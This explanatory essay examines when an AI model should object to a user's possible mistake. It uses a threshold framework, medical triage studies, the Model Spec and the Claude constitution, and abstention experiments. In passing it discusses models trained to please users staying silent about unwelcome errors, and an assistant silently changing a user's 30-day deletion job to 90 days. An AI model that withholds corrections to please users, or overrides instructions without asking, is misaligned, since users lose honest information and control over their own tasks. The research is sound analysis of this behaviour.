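Users' past reactions are also evidence of what is at stake for them. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, infer a model's priorities from its choices by finding the probability at which it starts to act. A developer could apply the same reasoning to a user who welcomes objections made at 20% confidence but dismisses those made at 10%. This user's threshold lies between the two, which implies that a correct objection helps them four to nine times as much as a needless one harms them.

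People react only to the objections they receive, so a record of their reactions tends to make needless objections look like the main problem. The user may also have dismissed those objections in a hurry, or while working on test copies where little was at stake. A threshold based on those reactions would then be too high for live data, and the assistant would object too rarely.

The task itself contains some clues to the stakes, most obviously whether the user can undo the action. But an action can look easier to undo than it is. In the PocketOS accident, the backups and the staging environment both suggested that little was at stake, but neither protected the live data. Labels and backups only show what somebody intended, so an assistant should check the actual connection and the location of the backups when it can.

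Effects on other people raise the stakes, but the conversation may barely mention those people. A file called "list.csv" could hold a shopping list or the addresses of 40,000 customers. A deadline can raise or lower the threshold for objecting, because an interruption does more harm to someone who is short of time, but a mistake also leaves less time for repairs. Experts are less likely to be mistaken and more likely to catch a slip unaided, so a user's expertise should affect the assistant's confidence and its estimate of the user's own checking. Expertise doesn't lower the stakes, which may even be higher for experts because companies let them work on the live database and keep beginners on test copies.

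### Comparing policies over a range of costs

With clues this unreliable, a developer may only be able to say that the right threshold is somewhere between, say, 5% and 20%. Decision curve analysis, the method behind Hoessly's two checks, compares policies across such a range. For each threshold t, it calculates a policy's net benefit:

correct objections − needless objections × t / (1 − t)

The multiplier puts needless objections on the same scale as correct ones. At a threshold of 10%, the multiplier is one ninth, so nine needless objections cancel out one correct one.

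Suppose 20 of 100 users are mistaken. An eager assistant objects to 50 users, 18 of them mistaken. A reserved assistant objects to 12 users, 10 of them mistaken. An assistant that never objects scores zero at every threshold.

| Threshold | Object to everyone | Eager assistant | Reserved assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17.5 | 17.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| 36% | −24.4 | 0.2 | 8.9 |

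The eager assistant is best for thresholds from 4% to 21%, and the reserved one is best from 21% to 83%. A developer who is confident that the threshold lies between 5% and 20% can choose the eager assistant without settling on an exact figure. If the plausible range runs from 3% to 36%, neither assistant is best throughout, so better information about the stakes would be worth having. Each point on the curve applies one threshold to all the cases, so tasks with very different stakes need separate curves.

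### Tiny chances of huge losses

A single terrible possibility can outweigh everything else in the expected stakes, even if it is very unlikely. Suppose the assistant suspects a spelling mistake in a contract. Someone can always imagine a chain of events in which the mistake bankrupts a large company, a loss of a billion minutes. If the chance of that is one in ten million, it adds 100 minutes to the expected stakes and lowers the threshold for mentioning the mistake to below 5%. Someone could invent a similar story about almost any message, so an assistant that took such stories seriously would object to nearly everything. Philosophers discuss a closely related problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money in return for an unlikely but astronomically large reward.

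Objections could cause disasters too. For example, a user distracted by a query about spelling might miss the deadline for the contract. The imagined disasters on each side are not guaranteed to cancel out, however, and with a billion minutes at stake, a slight imbalance would determine whether the assistant should object.

A cap on losses is more promising. If the assistant counts no loss as more than 10,000 minutes, the bankruptcy adds a thousandth of a minute to the expected stakes, and the 3,000 minutes for the live database are unaffected. The drawback is that the assistant treats the destruction of a hospital's records as no worse than losing 10,000 minutes of work. This rarely changes the decision, because a loss of 10,000 minutes that is sure to happen already gives a threshold of 0.05%, and current models can hardly estimate probabilities that small. However, the cap doesn't correct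 moderate exaggeration. A 5% chance of a capped loss still adds 500 minutes and gives a threshold of about 1%.

The assistant could also require some evidence before it considers a possibility. The planning document is evidence for the 90-day period, and nothing in the conversation supports the story about the bankruptcy. This works well for far-fetched losses but less well for ordinary human error. Suppose that people mistype the retention period in 0.5% of deletions from live databases. Checking with every one of these users would save ten minutes on average, even when a particular request shows no sign of a mistake. A strict demand for evidence would rule out that check, although ordinary software takes the same kind of precaution with confirmation prompts.

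Another reply starts from the damage that needless objections do to later ones. Let δ be the drop in the heeding rate after each needless objection, and let n be the number of later correct objections, about equally large losses, that this drop will affect. The harm of a needless objection then includes δn(1 − s)L, where s is again the chance that users catch the mistake themselves. This harm grows in proportion to L, just as the benefit h(1 − s)L does. For very large L, all the other costs become negligible and the threshold approaches

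δn / (h + δn)

If users heed 50% of warnings, and that rate drops by one percentage point for one later warning of the same importance, the threshold is about 2%, however large the loss. Higher stakes alone therefore can't drive it to zero.

The result depends on similar dangers coming up again. If the chance of another correct warning about an equally large loss is only 1%, the threshold falls to 0.02%. When a disaster is unlike anything else the user will ever face, protecting later warnings gives the assistant little reason to stay silent. It then has to rely on the cap and on requiring evidence that the disaster could really happen.

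Users can misstate the stakes as well, deliberately or by mistake. A user who exaggerates them, for example by writing that lives depend on a spreadsheet, will get more objections and mostly waste their own time. But if a user falsely writes "it's only a test copy", the assistant will object less, and customers and colleagues may bear much of the loss. The assistant should therefore be slower to accept a claim that lowers the stakes than one that raises them. Under the simple costs, at 20% confidence, "it's only a test copy" justifies silence only if it is true at least 99.6% of the time.

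### What triage tests show about models' judgement

Some of the most detailed evidence on how models judge stakes comes from medical triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public's health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 short case descriptions, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each case in 16 contexts, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient passed on false reassurance or false alarm. Three physicians set the right answer for each case on a four-level scale, from monitoring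 at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

In half of the vignettes, only one triage level was right. In those vignettes, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses (65%) about patients who could have stayed at home, although it sent none of them to the emergency department. It was most accurate in the middle of the scale, at 93% for patients who needed to see a doctor within weeks.

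The figure of 52% rests on only four vignettes about two illnesses, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if changing the patient's race or sex barely affects the answer. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. It seems to have recognised emergencies with obvious signs but missed some in which the danger was that the illness would get worse. With the asthma patient, it mentioned a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A deletion job scheduled for midnight is similar because nothing looks wrong during the conversation.

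Irrelevant details also affected its judgement. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable, false reassurance or alarm from other people raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. It had no significant effect in clear cases. More worryingly, a banner directing people to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who described suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 when the same description came with normal laboratory results, even though those results did not reduce the danger.

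The answer format strongly affected the results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the original vignettes, without the variations in context. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, which restricted answers to one of four letters. When the cases were rewritten in a patient's words and the models answered in free text, the rate was 50%. With the same rewritten cases and a one-letter answer, it was 21%.

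In every free-text failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, and the AI judges placed that advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. The physician who audited a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original study's view that the asthma case was a clear emergency. Some of the measured failure therefore comes from forcing a nuanced answer into one of four categories, although the models may also have given different advice in each format.

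About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, for example by telling a diabetic patient to check their blood sugar and go to the emergency department if it was high. A similar answer about software would be "If this is the live database, check the retention period first." Conditional advice like this is sensible when the stakes are unknown, but a multiple-choice test that accepts only one letter counts it as indecision or error.

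### Good ranking, arbitrary thresholds

A wrong recommendation can come from a poor estimate of the danger or from a poor choice of threshold. To separate the two, Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of an emergency in one conversation and for a recommendation in another. They used 576 of the same triage cases, of which 64 were emergencies. All the models ranked the cases well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time.

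The recommendations differed far more. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and referred about 10% of the other patients unnecessarily. The other models in the main comparison caught between 94% and 100% and referred between 12% and 28% unnecessarily. Even a system with the worst figure from each range would do better than ChatGPT Health if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and few doctors would put the ratio lower than that.

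Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against unnecessary referrals explains much of the under-triage. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught about 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers also couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health, whose instructions are not public.

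When nobody stated any priorities, the models' implied cost ratios varied widely, and even the same model's ratio shifted with the amount of reasoning it used. A developer who leaves the stakes unstated therefore accepts a threshold that nobody chose. Most of the models' probabilities were also badly calibrated, so the same cut-off would not suit them all. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital first choose its cost ratio, then find the best cut-off for its model using a modest set of cases reviewed by its own doctors.

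Psychiatric cases show a similar pattern with the errors reversed. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots under-triaged only 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. They ranked the cases in roughly the right order, but their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, mainly because they used different cutoffs between urgency levels. Adjusting each chatbot's cutoffs raised average accuracy from 51% to 68% without missing more emergencies, at least on reworded versions of the same cases.

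The chatbots' stated confidence gave almost no warning of errors, because it was "high" in 96% of the responses, including all 23 missed emergencies. In most of the misses, the chatbot recognised severe deterioration but gave more weight to the absence of a familiar alarm signal such as suicidal intent. In one, the patient was a parent who could no longer care for three young children, and the chatbot gave too little weight to the children's immediate danger. Chatbots can evidently overlook effects on third parties even when the message describes them in full.

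More recent models still vary in how often they underestimate urgency. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 did so for 8% of high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 16% and Grok 4.1 for 22%, with 50 responses from each model.

Triage is an imperfect stand-in for objecting. The patient has asked for advice, so the model never has to decide whether speaking up is worth an interruption, and often the patient has no plan for it to contradict. A needless objection also usually wastes less time than an unnecessary trip to hospital, minutes rather than hours. These tests therefore don't directly estimate how often an assistant would object wrongly or miss a user's mistake. They do suggest that developers should worry less about whether a model can tell serious cases from trivial ones and more about where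 it sets the threshold by default.

### Recognising high stakes in ordinary conversations

Outside medicine, an assistant first has to notice that a conversation is about something serious. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect this. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. The researchers trained the probes on invented conversations and tested them on other data, including medical dialogues and requests to use software tools. On average, a high-stakes conversation scored higher than a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time.

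The probe again ranks conversations well, but that doesn't make it a reliable alarm. When the best probe was limited to flagging 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If one conversation in 100 is high-stakes, about 70% of its flags would be false. The test was also easier than real use because the researchers had removed conversations with ambiguous stakes. Single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes led it to underrate a serious situation.

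False flags matter less if they only lower the objection threshold and the user never sees them. A missing flag is harder to rely on. Suppose a detector with these error rates were used to distinguish live databases from test copies. A flag would raise the chance that the database is live from 5% to 69%, but the absence of one would lower it only to 2.9%. Under the simple costs, objecting becomes worthwhile at 0.37%, well below either figure, so the assistant should object whether or not there is a flag.

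A detector also can't find facts that the conversation doesn't contain, and these can change the stakes considerably. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to general questions about health and money. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer twice, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile written by a health or finance professional. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with large debts, a chronic illness and little support, adding the profile lowered the ratings from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, the ratings stayed the same or rose. Nobody checked the judge against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

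Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by supplying the missing facts themselves. They added up to five facts about the user to each question, choosing either those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set fully closed the gap. Five well-chosen facts still leave out circumstances that could make ordinary advice harmful, and users may not know which ones matter.

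It may help to give a model a list of the kinds of personal information it might be missing. *The Severance Problem* (2026) tested such a list, which contained no facts about the particular user, on 30 invented requests for advice, on subjects from substance use to parenting. The list improved both the quality and the safety of the answers. It was also useful when the model already had some information about the user. In one case, the model held back a letter the user had requested and first asked about his oncologist.

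## What developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models set out how each company wants its assistants to behave, including when they should correct users or ask before acting. Neither company gives a numerical threshold. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that its guidance for grey areas should make models more consistent "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". Some of the rules make the duty to speak depend on what is at stake, while others apply regardless.

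### Where OpenAI's rules depend on the costs

One passage in the October 2025 Model Spec fits the deletion request almost exactly. OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to take special care if the user "may have made a mistake in their message", for instance by leaving out a "not" or misremembering something. The assistant should then lean towards asking for confirmation "before taking any potentially costly actions". Deleting customer records is such an action, and an employee who writes 30 days when the planning document says 90 may well have misremembered. Under this rule, the assistant wouldn't need to ask about a suspected slip in a harmless request.

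Elsewhere the rules make the trade-off explicit. The assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against "the inconvenience of asking the user", or roughly the stakes against the effort of checking. When it acts on a user's behalf and the goal is unclear, it should minimise "expected irreversible costs", which depend on how likely a misunderstanding is and how hard it would be to undo.

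In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, it should ask which of three teams they mean, unless it already knows which one they follow. Little is at stake in either case, but a guess about the Giants is more likely to be wrong. In another example, a developer wants code translated and only code in return. The assistant would violate the rules by asking which environment the code will run in, although the answer might be useful.

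OpenAI also warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". The same harm to later warnings raised the threshold for the test copy from 71% to 93%, though OpenAI doesn't say how large it expects the harm to be.

Sometimes the assistant can reduce the stakes instead. In one example, a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, and the approved reply proposes archiving them so the user can get them back. If the assistant moved the customer records to an archive and someone could restore them in ten minutes, a mistake on the live database would be no worse than one on the test copy. In the simplest version of the calculation, the threshold would rise from 0.2% to 36%, and at 20% confidence the assistant would have no reason to question the retention period. It should still tell the user about the archive, because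 the company may have promised its customers to erase their data.

OpenAI lists instructions "suspected to be mistaken" among those that don't apply, and says the assistant should typically ignore such instructions. An assistant that read this clause literally and in isolation might quietly set the job to 90 days, which would be wrong four times out of five. The more sensible reading is that the assistant should ask, because the clause refers to the passage about asking for confirmation.

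### Duties that do not vary with cost

The honesty rules include no similar weighing of downsides. By default, the assistant should not lie, and OpenAI counts it as a lie of omission to deliberately withhold information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". OpenAI also rules out white lies and says the assistant should not change its position "solely to agree with the user".

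The rules apply even when the stakes are negligible. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fries in a hotel room. A reply that only praises the poem breaks the rules because it doesn't mention that the poem lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply mentions the pattern and adds that ignoring it is fine. An assistant that considered only the loss from an uncorrected mistake would probably not mention the pattern, but this user asked for an opinion, so the comment hardly interrupts them.

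Even these duties are somewhat flexible. The word "materially" presumably excludes trifles, although OpenAI doesn't say how much a fact must matter. In another example, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. A flat "no" is the wrong answer because the user may be a parent with a child listening, so the approved reply says that some people believe in her and some don't.

The rules also differ in how easily users can change them. The advice on when to ask a question and when to make an assumption is a guideline, so context alone can override it. Only explicit instructions can override the rules on lying and flattery. In the October 2025 text, the passage about confirming suspected mistakes was at the highest level, where neither users nor developers could override it. A user in an obvious hurry might therefore get fewer clarifying questions, but the hurry alone would not permit the assistant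 to flatter them.

### The October 2026 revision

The 29 October 2026 version reorganises the Model Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both would cover the customers whose records the job deletes.

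Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the older passages probably still reflect what OpenAI wants fairly well. The new text is more explicit about choices that users may regret. Under it, the model should consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", with an angry email given as the example. The model can raise such points "when appropriate", but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz summarizes this as warning people when they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead.

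That settles who decides, but not how likely or serious a regret must be before the model mentions it. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what the model should do in difficult cases. Most people would want a warning before sending a furious message to their boss. It is less clear whether the model should warn them about a slightly curt note to a supplier, and the answer depends on the threshold.

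OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can explicitly override. An employee who runs deletions all day could presumably tell the assistant to skip some of its precautions. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment from Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Such permission seems reasonable for someone's own files, but it is harder to justify for customer records, because the customers had no say in it.

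### Anthropic's constitution and the range of senders

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution explains the reasons for its guidance to Claude and sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution generally ranks ethics above helpfulness when the two conflict. That ranking is a reason not to flatter a user, but it doesn't determine which small errors are worth mentioning.

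Anthropic advises imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and finding the response that would be best across all of them, which is close to a calculation. The advice is mainly about requests that a few senders might misuse, but the same reasoning works for mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to rewrite a cake recipe without the walnuts. The recipe also contains almond flour. Of these people, 980 simply dislike walnuts, and 20 are baking for someone with a nut allergy and haven't noticed the flour. Suppose too that each of those 20 cakes would lead to an allergic reaction that takes up 600 minutes of people's time. (Minutes are a poor measure of an allergic reaction, but they keep the units the same.) With the earlier values of V = 1 and F = 4, pointing out the flour to everyone gives

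20 × 600 − 1,000 × 1 − 980 × 4 = 7,080 minutes saved

Dividing by 1,000 gives 7.08 minutes per sender. The formula for a single user gives the same answer with p at 2% and L at 600 minutes, so imagining the senders averages the time lost over users, as the assistant did when it didn't know which database was live. Imagining whole people also guards against averaging confidence and stakes separately when the two are linked.

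How good the average is depends on whom the assistant imagines. If it imagines only people who dislike walnuts, it will never mention the flour. Since all 1,000 people receive the same reply, the 980 have to read a warning they don't need. A conditional warning, like the one about the live database, would take less of their time.

### Should objections have a price at all?

So far, the threshold has come from weighing the downsides case by case, as Horvitz did for LookOut and Trębacz and colleagues did for code review. People who take this view think attention is scarce and an assistant should use it where it does the most good.

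On a rival view, honesty includes correcting falsehoods, so an honest adviser doesn't let a false statement stand just because it would do little harm. OpenAI gives a practical reason for a similar position. It calls defaults such as truthfulness "anchors for trust and predictability", and users and developers can change these defaults only by explicit instruction.

Others would defer to users, who know their own situation and are entitled to take risks. OpenAI's rules also partly reflect this view. In the October 2025 text, the assistant is "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" and should respect their final decisions even when it pushes back.

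In their simplest forms, the three views lead to different actions.

| Case | Weigh the costs | Correct falsehoods | Defer to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user planning a party remarks that Einstein failed maths at school, which is a myth | Stay silent | Correct it | Stay silent unless asked |
| The 30-day deletion on the live database, at 20% confidence | Object | No known falsehood to correct | Schedule the job |
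| A user who knows the odds puts their savings into a friend's restaurant | Object if the expected loss is large | Stay silent | Stay silent |

The second row shows a gap in the honesty view. The assistant thinks the employee is probably right, so it has no falsehood to correct. A duty to speak only when the assistant believes a statement is false works like a fixed threshold of 50% or more, and under it the assistant would say nothing before the deletion. OpenAI's rule on withholding information covers a broader sense of honesty. The document with the 90-day period could materially change the employee's understanding even if it is out of date, so the assistant has a reason to mention it.

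The broader duty, however, is hard to apply to every error. A long report may contain dozens of small inaccuracies, and a reader who has to go through all of them may miss the one that matters. Once the assistant chooses which to mention, or even which to put first, it is again judging which corrections are worth the reader's attention. Someone who values honesty can accept this and still insist that the assistant never repeat a false claim as its own. If the party invitation itself has to say that Einstein failed maths, the assistant can't avoid the problem by staying silent, because it would be writing the falsehood.

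Weighing the harms and benefits of objecting makes an assistant's silence harder to interpret. Suppose 10% of users' claims are wrong, and the assistant detects 90% of the errors and never objects needlessly. If it mentions every error it detects, a claim that passes without comment has a 1.1% chance of being wrong. If it mentions only half of them, the chance is 5.8%. The errors it leaves out should be trivial, and a user who knows the policy can then take silence to mean "nothing worth your time", but only if the assistant judges the stakes well. A model trained to please people might also give heavy weight to a user's irritation, and so stay silent about the mistakes the user would least like to hear about.

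The best argument for deference is that the assistant, as OpenAI acknowledges, "rarely knows the user's full situation", including what safeguards exist outside the model. In the restaurant case, it might count the savings in full and leave out the friendship. Someone who weighs the stakes can reply that the user's own values belong in the calculation, and that a person who has considered the odds and accepted them isn't mistaken. The two views then agree about informed choices but differ when the assistant can't tell whether a choice is informed. In that situation, mentioning the missing fact once leaves the user just as free to go ahead. The argument for deference is weakest when other people bear the loss, because the employee can accept risks for themselves but not for the customers.

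After objecting once, the assistant also has to decide whether to object again. Suppose the employee replies that the company changed its policy in the spring, and the assistant's confidence that the employee is mistaken falls to 1%. That is still above the simplest threshold for a live database, 0.2%, but that threshold ignores how rarely people change their minds when they hear the same point twice. If only 5% of mistaken users would heed a second objection, and 40% would catch the mistake themselves, the threshold becomes 5/94, or 5.3%, and the assistant should schedule the job, just as it would if it deferred to the employee.

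### Contesting only what a decision turns on

A 2026 proposal called premise governance offers a way to choose which errors to contest without estimating how much harm each could do. The assistant contests a premise only if a decision depends on it. The retention period qualifies because it determines which records the job deletes, but the myth about Einstein doesn't, because the party will go ahead either way.

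In the threshold formula, a false premise that would change no decision has zero stakes, so no level of confidence justifies an objection. Under the proposal, the assistant can therefore ignore a large class of errors without estimating anything in minutes. A tiny discrepancy can deserve attention if it would change a decision, while a glaring historical blunder may not.

However, an unimportant decision can also depend on a premise. What happens to the test copy depends on the retention period too, yet at 20% confidence an objection there wastes 2.2 minutes on average. The assistant could use the proposal as a first filter and then apply the threshold to whatever passes it. The assistant also has to know what the user is deciding, which is often unclear when someone just asks for information. A student who believes the myth about Einstein may not be deciding anything today, but may repeat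 it in an exam next month. Someone who sees correction as a matter of honesty would add that people have an interest in believing true things even when they never act on them.

### What the rules can and cannot show

Published rules are evidence of what a developer intends, so they help a user tell a fault from a deliberate choice. Under OpenAI's October 2025 text, an assistant that suspected a mistake but deleted the records without asking would be malfunctioning. One that ignored a possible typo in a private note might be doing what OpenAI wants.

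Developers' published rules are much weaker evidence of what models do than of what developers ask for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the October revision, quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, it might learn to ask for confirmation whenever it sees the word "delete", then overwrite a database without asking because the command used a different word.

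OpenAI measures how well its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test with 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Spec as it stood before the October revision. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the comparison, in 87%.

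These figures are weak evidence about objections. Guo and Wolfe don't report a separate score for correcting users, and such a score would be very rough because the test averages fewer than three conversations per point. They caution against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, because the test doesn't weight cases by importance. Writing three haikus when the developer allowed only one counts as a failure, just as missing a serious mistake would. The test also leaves out settings where the model acts on the user's behalf, and the rule about confirming costly actions matters most in those settings.

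Even perfect compliance on such a test would not reveal a model's threshold for objecting. Measuring it would require pairs of conversations with the same evidence of a mistake but different consequences, such as the same 30-day request for a test copy and for a live database.

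## Experiments on whether models act on stated stakes

A simple experiment can show whether a model changes its threshold when the consequences change. Researchers ask a factual question and tell the model how many points it will get for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Then they ask the same question with a larger penalty for a wrong answer. A model that follows the scoring should now say "I don't know" more often, because the question is equally hard but a wrong answer loses more points.

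These experiments concern a model's doubts about its own answers, not about a user's claims. They are still informative because the model's choice has the same structure as choosing whether to object or stay silent. Researchers can also state the stakes exactly and check every answer.

### The scoring rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most tests of AI models reward guessing. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can only help. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempts almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

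Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question and give partial credit for abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t. If c is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns c points on average, so it beats abstaining when c is greater than t. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

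A penalty for wrong answers gives the same rule. Subtract t from each of the three scores and divide by 1 − t. A right answer still earns 1 point, an abstention now earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

t / (1 − t)

This changes only the scale, so the best choice stays the same. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 3, a model whose answer has probability c of being right earns c − 3(1 − c) on average by answering, which is above zero when c is above 75%. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. Decision curve analysis applies the same ratio to needless objections.

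### Three possible failures

If a model abstains equally often whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, there are at least three possible reasons. Its training or the question format may keep it from treating "I don't know" as an available reply. It may have that option and a reasonably accurate confidence estimate, but never compare the estimate with the threshold. Or it may lack a usable probability. For example, a model that assigns 99% confidence to every answer will never abstain at a 90% threshold, even if it follows the rule perfectly.

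*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) tests for each of these problems on a shared set of questions. It covers 12 checkpoints (versions saved at successive stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

Moon tested whether the checkpoints treated abstention as an available reply by stating Kalai and colleagues' rule with and without the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

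| | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The 91% therefore does not by itself show that the models understood the rule.

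Heavy abstention was reasonable for these models, which got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when Moon told them never to abstain. A model that already abstains on 93% of questions also has little room to abstain more. But four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and a higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Decisions on the same question were also inconsistent across thresholds. A model that declines a question at a 75% threshold should not answer it at 90%, unless the stated threshold has changed its confidence. Without the extra line, the checkpoints reversed in this way at least once on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may be random variation.

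The rule's wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At the same 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55%. If objections work the same way, telling an assistant to speak up when the stakes are high might make it object far more often about test copies as well as live databases. A developer who tried the instruction only on live databases would miss the extra objections about test copies and think the instruction had worked.

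### Giving the model the probability

In the next test, Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so the model did not have to judge its own confidence. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, that probability and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% or 75% and abstain at 90%.

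The checkpoints barely responded to the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The final version of OLMo 3 was one of the more responsive. When the threshold was 50%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated probability of 55%. When the threshold was 90%, that point rose only to 68%, about a third of the increase the rule requires.

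Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own judgement of the answer about as much weight as the probability Moon supplied, so they may have discounted that number. OLMo 3 mostly used the supplied probability, so it more likely failed to apply the threshold.

Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, each with 14 billion parameters, did better on the same measure, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers, with the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could partly apply the rule to a probability they were given, but this ability had little effect when they had to supply the probability themselves.

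Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, had found a similar gap in six older commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, a right answer to a graduate-level science question earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. Refusing was always the best choice, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers offered a plain gamble with the same payoffs and no science question, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time, so they could evidently work out the best choice when that was the only task.

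Models scored better when the researchers made three separate requests, first for an answer, then for the probability that it was right, and finally for a decision about whether to submit it. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so that the threshold was 89%, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31 per question. That is still worse than the zero a model would get by refusing everything. Putting the same three steps in a single prompt barely helped, giving an average of −3.43. Separate requests also helped two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

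This is a further reason for having an assistant estimate the chance of a mistake before it considers the consequences.

### Penalties and larger models

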